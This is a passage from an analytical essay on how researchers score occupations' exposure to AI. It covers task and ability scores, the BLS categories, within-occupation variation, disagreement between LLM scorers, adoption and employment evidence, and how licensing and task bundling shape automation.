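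The best-known result of the 2023 study is that about 19 percent of American workers could see at least half of their tasks affected. Eloundou and colleagues had employment figures by occupation but no data on what individual workers did, so the 19 percent are workers in occupations whose task lists are at least half exposed. That figure may include people who do hardly any of the exposed tasks and leave out people who do mostly exposed tasks.

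### Scoring abilities instead of tasks

Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans developed an older method that starts from the abilities an occupation requires, such as understanding written text or keeping one's balance. They asked online survey respondents whether each of ten AI applications, such as speech recognition, was related to each ability. An occupation's score averages these responses across its abilities, with more weight on those that O*NET rates as more important for the work.

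Scoring abilities depends even more on the occupation than scoring tasks does. A lawyer who drafts contracts and one who argues in court both need to read closely and reason well, so their abilities probably differ less than their tasks. The two lawyers might get similar scores even if they were scored separately.

Despite their different starting points, the two methods rank occupations similarly. Rai (2026), in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, found a correlation of 0.86 between them across 773 occupations. But both scores also correlate with a simple index of how much cognitive ability an occupation needs, at 0.85 for Felten's and 0.70 for Eloundou's. A third measure, which Michael Webb built by comparing the text of AI patents with task descriptions, has almost no correlation with either score. Much of the agreement between the two methods may therefore only reflect that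 both rank desk work above manual work, which is little help in comparing one desk job with another.

### The four official categories

The Bureau of Labor Statistics combined five existing measures to make the categories it published in August 2026, and didn't score any tasks itself. Three are theoretical: Felten's, Eloundou's, and one by Andrea Eisfeldt and colleagues. The other two use records of what people do with AI, one from Anthropic's Claude and one from Microsoft's Copilot.

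The bureau first converted each measure to percentile ranks, so an occupation that scores higher than 80 percent of the others gets 0.80. It took the median of the three theoretical ranks and the median of the two usage ranks, which gave every occupation two numbers. A clustering algorithm then sorted the occupations into low, moderate, high and very high exposure.

Some measures did not cover every occupation. Of the 4,155 ranks needed (831 occupations times five measures), 211 were missing, affecting 75 occupations. The bureau predicted the missing ranks from the other measures and the occupation's major group.

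The five measures are not fully independent. Eisfeldt's uses GPT-3.5 Turbo to apply Eloundou's rubric, and Anthropic's counts only tasks that AI could speed up according to Eloundou's ratings. An occupation's theoretical rank is the median of its ranks on Eloundou's, Eisfeldt's and Felten's measures, so it always falls within the range of the first two, which share a rubric, however far away its rank on Felten's is.

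The bureau says the categories are not forecasts of employment, wages or productivity, or estimates of how likely employers are to adopt AI or replace workers with it. They also don't distinguish between AI that does a task and AI that helps a person do it. The usage data don't show whether people in a given occupation used AI at work, because the companies match conversations to tasks, not to workers' occupations. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) find in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* that exposure scores explain only some of the differences in adoption.

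"Very high" is also relative to other occupations, so if AI became much better at every task but the ranking stayed the same, no occupation would change category. The theoretical measures are based on AI no newer than mid-2023, so the categories leave out most of what current agents can do. The bureau's list of limits omits the possibility that people in the same occupation differ in exposure, which matters a great deal to someone who looks up their own occupation to plan a career.

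The categories are also separate from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' employment projections. The bureau's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* explains that they assume technology will advance about as fast as in the past. The bureau adjusts the projections for AI only where it finds convincing evidence.

### Two lawyers and a paralegal

A small example shows what happens when people with different work share a score. The numbers are invented. Suppose legal work consists of four tasks, and that we know exactly how exposed each one is and how three people divide their time:

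| Task | Task score | Contract lawyer | Trial lawyer | Paralegal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Document work | 0.9 | 70% | 20% | 60% |
| Research | 0.8 | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| Court work | 0.1 | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| Client contact | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| **Exposure** | | **0.82** | **0.44** | **0.81** |

The contract lawyer's score, for instance, is

(0.7 × 0.9) + (0.2 × 0.8) + (0 × 0.1) + (0.1 × 0.3) = 0.82

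If half of all lawyers are like the contract lawyer and half are like the trial lawyer, the occupation's average is 0.63. A researcher who defines high exposure as a score above 0.7 will report that no lawyers are highly exposed, when half of them are. If all paralegals are like the one in the table, the same researcher will count all of them as highly exposed. The contract lawyer and the paralegal have nearly the same exposure, but the researcher classifies them differently because they have different occupational labels.

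The average can also overstate how many lawyers are highly exposed. If three-quarters of lawyers worked on contracts, the average would be about 0.73, and the researcher would count all lawyers as highly exposed, including the quarter who spend much of their time in court. When contract lawyers reach about 68 percent of the occupation, the average passes 0.7 and the reported share of highly exposed lawyers jumps from zero to 100 percent, though the true share has hardly changed.

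The average is still accurate for lawyers as a group, so it is enough to estimate how many hours of lawyers' work AI could speed up. The label leads to errors when a researcher applies a cutoff or treats the group's average as a fact about one person.

The example also assumes that a task is equally exposed whoever does it. But "document work" could mean a standard lease for one lawyer and an unusual appeal brief for another. If the trial lawyer's documents scored 0.6, her exposure would fall from 0.44 to 0.38. O*NET has one statement for each task in an occupation, so a researcher who relies on it can't make that adjustment.

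### How 47 percent became 9 percent

The same problem with cutoffs led to a well-known dispute in the 2010s. In 2013 the Oxford researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47 percent of American workers were in jobs that computers could perform within 10 to 20 years. They had experts judge whether a sample of occupations could be automated, then used a statistical model to extend those judgments to the rest. They gave each occupation one probability and counted everyone in an occupation above 70 percent as being at high risk.

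Other researchers then applied the American probabilities to the workforces of other countries, and estimated that about 35 percent of jobs in Finland and 59 percent in Germany were at risk. They assumed that a bookkeeper in Helsinki did the same work as one in Ohio, so the differences between countries could come only from how many people worked in each occupation.

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, objected that machines take over tasks and not whole occupations. They used PIAAC, an international survey that asks adults what they do at work. They built a statistical model relating Frey and Osborne's occupational probabilities to the tasks individual workers reported, and used it to predict each worker's probability of automation. Only 9 percent of American workers had a probability above 70 percent. The share also averaged 9 percent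 across the 21 countries they studied, ranging from 6 percent in Korea to 12 percent in Austria.

One of the three economists' main examples was bookkeeping clerks, whose jobs Frey and Osborne had given a 98 percent chance of automation. In the World Economic Forum's *A robot is coming for your job?* (2016), the economists replied that most of these clerks also deal with people face to face, which they thought machines were unlikely to do soon. Policy Network, a think tank, explained the lower figure partly by specialization, since people in the same occupation find different niches that are hard to automate.

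The two studies behind the drop from 47 to 9 percent differed in more than whether they scored occupations or individual workers. *Revisiting the Risk of Automation* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage, 2017) isolated the effect of that choice. With everything else kept the same, the share of American jobs at high risk was 38 percent when everyone in an occupation shared a score, and 9 percent when each worker had their own. The change of unit therefore explains 29 points of the 38-point drop, or about three-quarters. The remaining 9 points presumably come from differences in the data and in how the studies matched occupations.

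Even the 29 points may overstate how much workers differ. A model that predicts risk from a limited set of survey questions tends to score everyone closer to the average, because the questions don't cover everything that makes a job easy or hard to automate. Fewer workers then score above 70 percent, whatever their true risk. The workers' scores also came from the occupational judgments that the economists were criticizing, so the 9 percent is not an independent estimate of what machines could do.

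Both forecasts predate language models, so they are now mainly of historical interest. But the dispute showed that changing only the unit of analysis can cut an estimate of jobs at risk by three-quarters.

### Missing tasks

Other errors would remain even if researchers scored every worker separately. For example, the task list may be incomplete. *TaskNet* (Wang, Haupt and colleagues, 2026) used an automated system to interview 132 workers in six occupations about what they do, and combined 2,726 task reports into 202 statements. O*NET had no counterpart for 79 of these statements, and another 58 refined an existing O*NET description.

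The researchers checked the lists against reports from workers whose interviews they hadn't used. TaskNet covered 89 percent of the reported tasks and O\*NET covered 79 percent, according to Nordqvist's *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists* (2026). The gap was much smaller in a second test, which used employers' job postings. TaskNet covered 72.5 percent and O\*NET 70.2 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O\*NET Database* (2026).

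The first test probably favors TaskNet, since people who answer the same kind of interview are likely to describe their work in similar terms. The second test has a different weakness, because employers leave routine duties out of their postings. The true gap may lie between the two results. TaskNet matched only 75 percent of O*NET's 118 entries for these occupations, so about 30 official tasks never came up in the interviews. Some may be out of date, but the interviews could also have missed them, since they covered an average of only 22 people per occupation.

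O*NET's own samples can be about as small. Its O*NET entry for survey researchers, from August 2025, records 26 respondents.

When the TaskNet researchers used their lists to estimate AI exposure, some occupations' scores rose and others fell. The direction depends on what is missing. Suppose the lawyers in the example also spend a fifth of their time training junior colleagues, a task that scores 0.2 but is not on the list. Their true average would then be

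(0.8 × 0.63) + (0.2 × 0.2) ≈ 0.54

and not 0.63. If the missing task were billing, with a score of 0.9, the true average would be about 0.68.

AI also creates new tasks. Mercor, a company that supplies human experts to AI developers, attributed five of the new or changed tasks in TaskNet to AI, such as reviewing legal material that AI has written. A list from before 2023 could not include that work.

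The occupation label partly causes these gaps, because a task that only a few workers in an occupation do is easy to leave off a list meant for all of them. TaskNet includes more of the tasks that lawyers do, but it still makes one list per occupation, so it doesn't show which lawyers do each task.

### Unknown time shares

A complete list would still not show how long each task takes. Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) point out in *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work* that O*NET asks workers whether they do a task and how often, but not for how long. Some researchers give every task the same weight instead, while Anthropic's researchers had Claude estimate the time. Equal weights would lower the average for the lawyers in the example from 0.63 to 0.53, because court work would count as much as documents.

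Bouquet and Sheffi instead estimate weights from how often workers perform each task. They turn the survey's answers into a number of times per year, so a daily task counts 260 times and an hourly one 2,080 times. Workers who never do the task count as zero. If f<sub>ok</sub> is the average number of times a year that people in occupation o do task k, the task's weight is

w<sub>ok</sub> = f<sub>ok</sub> / Σ<sub>j</sub> f<sub>oj</sub>

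where the sum covers all the tasks in the occupation.

By this measure, an occupation's top three tasks account for about 31 percent of its work on average. The median occupation has 19 tasks, so equal weights would give three tasks only 16 percent and understate the importance of the main ones.

The weights also change the national estimate. Tasks that AI could speed up with the help of extra software account for 42 percent of employment but 52 percent of wages, because better-paid workers do more of them. A headline about "half of all work" would therefore be roughly right for wages but clearly too high for employment.

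The weak point is the assumption that every task takes equally long each time. Imagine a trial lawyer who edits a document every day for half an hour and goes to court twice a week for five hours:

| | Times per year | Hours per year | Share by frequency | Share by time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Document work | 260 | 130 | 71% | 20% |
| Court work | 104 | 520 | 29% | 80% |

If these were her only tasks, her exposure would be 0.67 by frequency and 0.26 by time. Bouquet and Sheffi acknowledge that their method may give too little weight to long tasks that people do rarely. This could matter a lot in law, research and other fields where the most important work comes in long stretches. Frequencies are still better evidence than equal weights because they come from workers.

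Interviewing individual workers about their hours would solve this problem, but dropping the occupation label alone would not. A researcher who had each lawyer's task list without times would still have to guess the weights. The label adds a separate error, because even perfect time shares for an occupation are averages. Lawyers in the example spend an average of 20 percent of their time in court, but half of them spend 40 percent there and the other half spend none.

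### Models that disagree about the same task

Most recent studies have a language model score the tasks, which is cheap enough to cover all of O*NET. The results can depend heavily on the model. *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* (Yin, Vu and Persico, 2026) gave three leading models Eloundou's rubric and the same tasks. Average exposure was 0.14 with one model and 0.51 with another, and the models gave the same label to only 57 to 73 percent of tasks.

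These differences affect research on employment. In one of the paper's analyses, using one model's scores, counties with more exposed workers lost jobs, and the effect was statistically significant. With another model's scores, the estimate was slightly positive and not significant. A researcher who used only one model could not have noticed that the result depended on the choice of model.

The scores of individual occupations also vary with the model that rates them. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* reports that Claude 4.5 rated accountants as highly exposed while Gemini 2.5 rated them much lower, and that the models disagreed about advertising managers and chief executives.

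Even a single model's labels can be inconsistent. When Mouchel and colleagues changed only the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, more than 20 percent of the labels changed. When they gave the models news reports, research abstracts and information about working conditions, fewer than 1.6 percent changed. Consistent labels can still be wrong, but where the two versions differed, human reviewers usually preferred the labels made with this evidence.

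However, the information about working conditions describes whole occupations, so with this method the label affects the task scores as well as the average.

Other studies find much more agreement between models. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) uses a different rubric, which rates whether AI could learn a task through reinforcement learning, or practice with automatic feedback. Occupation scores from three models correlated at about 0.97. *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026), a study of Chinese job advertisements, had fourteen models rate exposure to language models and found an agreement of 0.81, where 1 is perfect.

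Part of the contrast comes from what the studies measure. A correlation can be nearly perfect even if one model's scores are all twice as high as another's, so the 0.97 shows only that the models rank occupations alike. The 0.81 is stronger evidence of agreement, because that statistic also falls when one model scores consistently higher than another. Both studies also used different rubrics from Yin and colleagues, and a clearer question may get more consistent answers. In IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), Yin suggests that models may disagree because the meaning of exposure is unclear, and recommends publishing a range of estimates instead of one number.

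When researchers average a model's scores across twenty tasks, random errors partly cancel out, but the model's general tendency to score high or low does not. Converting scores to ranks, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics does, removes differences in overall level but can't settle whether accountants belong near the top of the list. Giving up occupations as the unit of study wouldn't settle such questions either, because even if every lawyer kept a perfect diary of tasks and hours, someone would still have to decide whether AI can halve the time it takes to draft a lease, and two models might give different answers.

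## Do occupation scores predict who uses AI and whose job changes?

Exposure scores describe what AI could do, so researchers test them against what happened later, such as who took up AI and where employment fell. Most of these tests give each worker their occupation's score. How much this distorts the results depends on whether that score is a correct average for the occupation.

### What a shared score does to an estimate

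Suppose that wage growth, y, depends on a worker's own exposure, x, in a straight line:

y<sub>i</sub> = a + b·x<sub>i</sub> + e<sub>i</sub>

Here b is the effect the researcher wants to measure, and e<sub>i</sub> covers everything else that affects worker i. The researcher can't observe x<sub>i</sub>, so she uses the true average of the worker's occupation, m<sub>o</sub>. Each worker's exposure is that average plus a personal deviation u<sub>i</sub>, so the equation becomes

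y<sub>i</sub> = a + b·m<sub>o</sub> + (b·u<sub>i</sub> + e<sub>i</sub>)

The deviations average zero within every occupation, so they add noise to the estimate of b without pushing it up or down. The estimate is less precise because a million workers in 600 occupations have at most 600 different scores.

This holds only if the relationship is a straight line, b is the same for everyone, and the averages describe the workers in the sample. It also requires that nothing else that affects wages varies systematically with the averages. If employers cut jobs only once AI can do 70 percent of the work, for example, the relationship is not a straight line and the estimate can be badly wrong.

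The result also changes if the average itself is wrong, because the task list is incomplete or a language model misjudged some tasks. If the errors are random, and unrelated to the true averages and to everything else that affects wages, the estimate shrinks toward zero:

expected estimate = b × Var(true average) / (Var(true average) + Var(error))

Suppose the standard deviation is 0.20 for the true averages and 0.10 for the errors. The fraction is then 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.01), or 0.8, so the researcher's estimate will be about 80 percent of the true effect. Errors that follow a pattern, such as those from a model that overrates all clerical work, can bias the estimate in either direction.

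Even an unbiased estimate predicts one person's outcome poorly. In the invented exposure example, contract lawyers score 0.82, trial lawyers 0.44 and the occupation 0.63. If full exposure lowered wage growth by 10 percentage points, the researcher would correctly predict a drop of 6.3 points for lawyers as a group. But wage growth would fall by 8.2 points for contract lawyers and 4.4 for trial lawyers, before counting everything else that affects their pay.

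### Who uses AI at work

Bick and colleagues tested the scores against workers' own reports. They used four rounds of an online survey, conducted from August 2025 to May 2026, each with about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64. Workers saw the ten most important tasks that O*NET lists for their occupation and marked which ones they do and which ones generative AI regularly helps them with. By May 2026, 45 percent of workers used generative AI for their jobs.

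Adoption ranged from 87 percent among computer and information research scientists to 5 percent among animal caretakers. The economists compared these rates with six exposure scores, including an early one from 2018 that rates how suitable work is for machine learning:

| Exposure score | Share of the differences between occupations it explains |
|---|---:|
| Felten's, based on abilities | 53% |
| Eloundou's, full weight on tasks that need extra software | 50% |
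| Eloundou's, half weight on those tasks | 40% |
| Webb's, based on patents | 23% |
| Eloundou's, language models alone | 5% |
| The 2018 machine learning score | 1% |

The best scores are therefore useful for ranking occupations. Eloundou's scores work much better if we assume that people have software built around the model, as many now do.

The scores are much worse at identifying which workers use AI. Felten's score and the better of Eloundou's each explain 8 to 9 percent of the variation between individual workers. Workers' exact occupations explain 17.6 percent, which is roughly the most that any score shared by a whole occupation could explain in these data. If we guessed the national rate of 45 percent for everyone, our typical error would be about 0.50 on a scale where 1 means a worker uses AI and 0 means they don't. Guessing the rate for each worker's occupation would reduce the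 error only to about 0.45.

Bick and colleagues describe adoption as "widespread but shallow". They report that at least a fifth of workers use generative AI in more than 80 percent of occupations, but at least half use it in only 40 percent. At the extremes, a worker's occupation is a good predictor of whether they use AI. About 95 percent of animal caretakers, for example, don't. But in an occupation where half the workers use it, a guess based on occupation alone will be right only half the time.

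Adoption also varies among people who do the same task, so these workers need not be doing different tasks. No task has an adoption rate above 70 percent. The task explains only 10.7 percent of the variation in whether a worker uses AI for it, and adding the worker's age, sex, race and education raises this to 13 percent. Accounting for who the individual worker is raises it to 44 percent, because some people use AI for much of their work and others for none of it. Occupation explains slightly more of the variation than task does, at 11.1 percent, so replacing occupations with tasks would not by itself reveal who uses AI.

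Some of the largest gaps between predicted and actual use are in office work. Eloundou's scores predict that 54 percent of receptionists use AI, but only 8 percent do. For medical secretaries, the figures are 61 and 17 percent. Bick and colleagues suggest that privacy rules, fixed procedures and limited technical skills limit these workers' use of AI. Chief executives and special education teachers use AI more than predicted, perhaps because they have more freedom in how they work. These explanations are plausible, but the survey didn't test them directly.

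The survey probably misses AI built into other software, since people may not notice it. It also used an automatic coder to assign occupations to about 60 percent of workers. Some of those codes must be wrong, which would make occupations look less informative than they are. But coding errors can't explain why people who do the same task differ so much.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

Using AI doesn't necessarily change a person's job. The most discussed evidence on employment comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million people at a fixed set of firms that use the payroll company ADP. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by Eloundou's scores and compares employment in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, with employment in June 2026.

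Among workers of all ages, employment grew by about 6 percent overall and by about 4 percent in the most exposed group of occupations, a small difference. The difference was large among workers aged 22 to 25, whose employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Their employment in the two most exposed groups is now about 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Older workers with the same occupations and scores show no comparable gap.

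Even for young workers, the score is far from a perfect predictor of employment growth. Their employment rose in about 30 percent of occupations in the most exposed group and about 60 percent in the least exposed group.

The gap was 15 percent in July 2025 and has widened since. Showing that AI caused it is harder. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* points out that exposed occupations may also differ in how much they over-hired during the pandemic, how easily people can work remotely, and how much they depend on immigrants. Any of these differences would break the assumption that nothing else varies with the score.

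Rising interest rates were an early alternative explanation. The three economists rejected it in a February note, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026). In the August version of their study, adjusting for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates leaves the result almost unchanged. Excluding technology firms or computer occupations doesn't remove it either.

Education is a more serious problem. In a longer-running sample of firms, young workers' employment in the most exposed group fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed. Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation halves the drop to 9 points, which is only weakly significant. In the sample that starts in 2021, the adjustment cuts the drop from 19 points to 6, which is not significant. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that this adjustment may remove part of AI's effect, since AI is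 good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach. That could be true, but the same pattern would appear if something unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, had hurt young graduates.

*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* raises the further objection that the decline in exposed jobs began too early for ChatGPT to have caused it. The payroll data partly support this. The most exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed early in the pandemic, then lost about 30. The first 13 points of that decline could be a return to normal, which was complete by late 2022, but the remaining 17 are harder to explain that way.

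The size of the gap also seems specific to firms in the ADP sample. From 2022 to 2024, young workers' employment in the most exposed group fell by 13 points relative to the least exposed in the ADP payroll data, but by only 2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, a drop not distinguishable from zero. The two estimates are close for professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points, and differ most for education, health and public administration. Changes in how the Census Bureau weighted its 2024 survey may account for some of the difference.

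If AI is responsible, we might expect the decline to be largest where employers adopted it. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found a similar decline among young workers in exposed occupations in Denmark, but firms that adopted AI did not account for it. In the American data, the decline is steepest in states where people use Claude most. But state averages are weaker evidence than firm-level data, and the ADP records don't show which employers use AI.

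### Scores based on observed use

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also replaced Eloundou's scores with records of how people use Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic classifies conversations by whether the user hands a task over to Claude or works on it with Claude's help. For workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 10 percent for each standard deviation that an occupation's use leaned toward handing tasks over. Working with Claude's help had no clear relationship with young workers' employment and a small positive one with employment among workers over 40. Newer usage data gave similar results. Two occupations that use AI equally often may have different prospects.

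These records share a weakness with the ones behind the official exposure categories, which is that they link conversations to tasks and not to the user's occupation. Bick and colleagues found that designing computer systems or applications makes up 16.7 percent of use in Anthropic's data but only 2.0 percent in their own survey. Similarly, editing accounts for 15.1 percent of ChatGPT use in OpenAI's data, but only 2.4 percent of workers are in occupations that have editing on their O*NET task list. A lawyer who asks a chatbot to tidy up a brief may raise the score for editors. These errors are systematic, so we can't assume that they only shrink the estimates.

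An earlier Anthropic study by Massenkoff and McCrory, *Labor Market Impacts of AI* (2026), combined usage records with estimates of what AI could do. It found no significant rise in unemployment among exposed workers since late 2022, but it did find tentative signs of slower hiring of young people. The hiring finding fits the payroll data, in which hiring also accounts for the gap.

*Rethinking Automation Risk*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago paper by Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), uses records of Microsoft Copilot conversations to compare the occupations where Copilot was most and least applicable. From 2019 to 2024, employment grew by about 4 percent in the most applicable group and fell by about 1 percent in the least applicable. Wages rose by more than 20 percent in both groups, before adjusting for inflation.

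They also grouped 70 of these occupations by Frey and Osborne's older automation probabilities. Average employment fell by 3 percent in high-risk occupations and by 6 percent in moderate-risk ones, but rose by 8 percent in low-risk ones. The high-risk group included both the largest loss, 51 percent among telemarketers, and the largest gain, 131 percent among models. Both occupations are also in the group with the highest AI applicability, based on Copilot's records.

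The Chicago results are good evidence against treating a high score as a forecast of job loss, but weak evidence about AI's effect. They cover a period that includes the pandemic and ends in 2024, leave out every occupation with a mid-range score, and combine workers of all ages. A decline limited to workers in their early twenties could easily go unnoticed in those totals.

### Which tasks the machine takes

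Occupations with equal scores can also have different outcomes because an average hides which tasks are exposed. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) conclude that demand for an occupation depends both on its average exposure and on how concentrated that exposure is in a few tasks. For example, the average is the same whether AI can do half of a worker's tasks completely and none of the rest, or half of every task, but only in the first case can the worker move to tasks that AI can't do.

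In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) focus on how much skill the exposed tasks require. Their main example compares accounting clerks with inventory clerks. Computers took over a great deal of routine work in both jobs. Accounting clerks mostly lost simple bookkeeping and kept the problems that need training. Inventory clerks lost the more skilled tasks, such as checking stock against specifications and computing prices, and were left with counting, weighing and shelving.

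In their model, a worker must be able to do every task that remains in the occupation. Removing the simple tasks leaves a harder job that fewer people can do, so pay rises and employment falls. Removing the expert tasks opens the job to more people, so employment rises and pay falls. The figures for the two occupations match these predictions:

| | Employment, 1980 | Employment, 2018 | Real hourly pay, 1980 | Real hourly pay, 2018 |
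|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Two occupations can't establish the theory, and the growth of warehousing probably also created jobs for inventory clerks. But Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations. They acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may also have fallen because each clerk became so productive that employers needed fewer of them.

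Their result strengthens the case for keeping occupations in the analysis, because a researcher who knows only that AI can do a task can't tell whether pay will rise or fall.

### Winners and losers in one occupation

Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, show how automation could affect workers differently even if they have the same occupation and task bundle. In their model, workers differ in how good they are at each task. When a machine takes over one task, workers spend more time on the others, and their pay depends more on how good they are at those.

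Two lawyers might both spend half their time on documents and half with clients. One is rated 9 out of 10 for documents and 5 for client work, and the other has the opposite ratings, so both average 7. If AI takes over the documents and both spend all their time with clients, the first lawyer's average falls to 5 and the second's rises to 9. Both had the same share of their work exposed to AI, so even a perfect record of their hours would not have predicted which one would gain.

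Freund and Mann estimated workers' skills from a long-running American survey of people's occupations and wages, then projected the effects of language models. They project that in highly exposed office jobs, the people best at processing information tend to leave and lose pay, while those better with customers or at coordinating work stay and gain. The largest gains go to newcomers whom the information work had kept out. Average pay in an exposed occupation can therefore rise even though many of the people who started in it lose pay.

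In the newer version of the paper, Freund and Mann (2026) project that moderate exposure benefits workers on average and high exposure harms them, with large differences within occupations. If this is right, the relationship between exposure and pay is not linear, and a single estimate of b would be misleading even if the exposure scores were perfect. Because these projections come from a model rather than observed changes in pay, they show how an occupation could divide into winners and losers but don't establish how many workers would be in each group.

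### From the group to one worker

Occupation scores predict group averages moderately well. They predict which occupations use AI more and, together with age, identify where hiring of young Americans has slowed. In the UK Civil Service, groups of jobs with higher average exposure later advertised fewer vacancies.

None of these results gives the risk for an individual worker. The 19 percent gap for young workers doesn't mean that a 24-year-old software developer has a 19 percent chance of losing her job. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap came from reduced hiring. Young workers have become less likely to leave their jobs since 2022, and the drop was at least as large in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. A classmate of hers who is still looking for a first job as a developer has more reason to worry, even though the same occupation score applies to both.

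## Does a license protect an occupation's tasks from automation?

Anyone may write software, so a company can hand a developer's tasks to AI as soon as AI does them well enough. A clinic can't do the same with prescriptions, because the law lets only certain license holders write them. In licensed work, the occupation's label therefore indicates who may do a task, who may sign the result and who is liable if it is wrong, none of which a task score shows.

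The occupation may be the right unit for deciding what an employer can delegate to AI, even where it is a poor guide to how people spend their week. For example, only a licensed engineer may approve the plans for a public bridge, even if unlicensed engineers can do the calculations. How much this requirement protects the licensed engineer's job depends on how easily an employer can separate the approval from the rest of the work.

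### Weak and strong bundles

Garicano, Li and Wu (2026) model that separation in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*. In their model, an occupation has two tasks, and AI can do one of them. The employer can keep both tasks in one human job, with AI as an assistant, or let AI do its task alone and pay a person only for the other. The choice depends on the cost of separating the tasks, which is low in a weak bundle and high in a strong one.

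A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows the mechanism. Let a be the hours a lawyer spends on drafting with AI's help, b the hours she spends with the client, and s the extra hours she needs to understand a draft she didn't write. Leaving aside the price of the AI and any change in her wage, separation saves labor if

b + s < a + b, which means s < a

For a standard lease, drafting might take two hours, the client meeting one hour, and catching up on a finished draft half an hour. Handing off the drafting would then cut her time from three hours to one and a half. For a disputed inheritance, catching up might take three hours, because much of what matters came up when talking with the family. Handing off the drafting would then raise her time from three hours to four, so she keeps both tasks.

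When the bundle is weak, the job narrows, and the effect on employment depends on demand. Suppose that the price falls in proportion to t, the hours of work per case, and that a 1 percent lower price brings in about ε percent more cases. Total hours of work are then proportional to

t<sup>1−ε</sup>

If t falls by half, total hours fall by about 29 percent when ε is 0.5, but rise by about 41 percent when ε is 1.5. Similarly, Garicano and colleagues find that in weak bundles, AI starts to displace workers once demand is inelastic enough, meaning that customers buy little more when the price falls.

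Pay can fall too if AI takes over the expert part of the job, as computers did with inventory clerks. In a strong bundle, the worker still sells the whole service and keeps a larger share of the revenue. Her job is safer but not guaranteed. If staff work twice as fast and customers don't want more of the service, the employer may need fewer workers.

Garicano's own example of a weak bundle shows that pay doesn't always fall. In Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, he reports that employment of travel agents is more than 60 percent below its dot-com-era peak because customers now book flights and hotels online. But average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87 percent of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99 percent in 2025. Online booking replaced the simple part of the job and left agents to plan complicated trips, much as computers replaced the simple bookkeeping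 done by accounting clerks. Some of the increase may also have come from the lowest-paid agents leaving first.

### Where liability enters

Garicano gives three reasons why separating tasks can be expensive. An employer often can't predict which tasks a customer will need, and doing one task can make a worker better at another. It can also be hard to tell who caused a mistake when several contributors produced one result. Liability is part of this last problem. If a person signs a document that AI drafted and it turns out to be wrong, the client and the regulator want to know who is responsible.

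Licensing law often makes the license holder responsible for the work. A cautious license holder will then want to check it closely, which makes it harder to separate the automated tasks from the rest of the job. But if the law requires only a signature, and checking takes a minute, an employer can split off signing as a small task of its own. The license would then protect the signing but very little of the other work. For example, one lawyer could sign hundreds of AI-written leases a week while the firm lets her colleagues go.

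In William Blair's interview *The Work AI Cannot Reach*, Garicano adds that strong bundles can last because removing the automated task would lose too much context, not only because someone has to take responsibility. A job can therefore have either legal protection through a license or a strong bundle without having the other.

### Radiologists and lawyers

According to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026), radiologists detect abnormalities, compare them with the patient's history, decide how urgent they are, communicate the results and sign the report. Garicano told the writer Yascha Mounk that looking at images takes only about 30 percent of their time. If AI did all of that work and separating it from their other tasks took no extra time, each radiologist could handle about 43 percent more cases (1 / 0.7 ≈ 1.43), but every case would still need a radiologist.

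In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five or ten years. Regulators have since cleared more than 500 AI products for medical imaging. Yet *Three Ways to Think About AI and Jobs* reports that the number of radiologists has grown 17 percent since 2016 and that their average salary has risen from about $350,000 to $570,000. An aging population needs more scans, so demand would probably have grown even without AI.

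Garicano and his coauthors attribute radiology's survival as a profession to its strong bundle of tasks. West (2025), in *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs*, objects that radiology is a poor guide to occupations without legal protection, because the law forbids patients to replace a human radiologist with AI. Either explanation would account for the profession's survival, so we can't tell from radiology alone which is right.

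An unlicensed job with a strong bundle would be a better test. Garicano's coauthor Yanhui Wu visited a Chinese customer service company that had used its own specialized AI model for two years. The company still needed human agents to notice what customers left unsaid and to calm conflicts that might otherwise end up on social media. A senior manager said that constantly switching between AI and people would cost too much. This suggests that bundles can hold without a license, but it is one company's account, and the company could change its mind if AI became better at handling upset customers.

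Lawyers show the opposite problem, because one license covers bundles of tasks of very different strength. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans imagines a lawyer whose service improves because AI reviews routine documents, giving her more time to understand the client's aims and test a strategy. A lawyer who sells standard leases has little else to offer once AI writes them. Both lawyers have the same legal monopoly in Georgia, so their occupational label shows which tasks outsiders may not do for clients, but not how well either job would survive automation.

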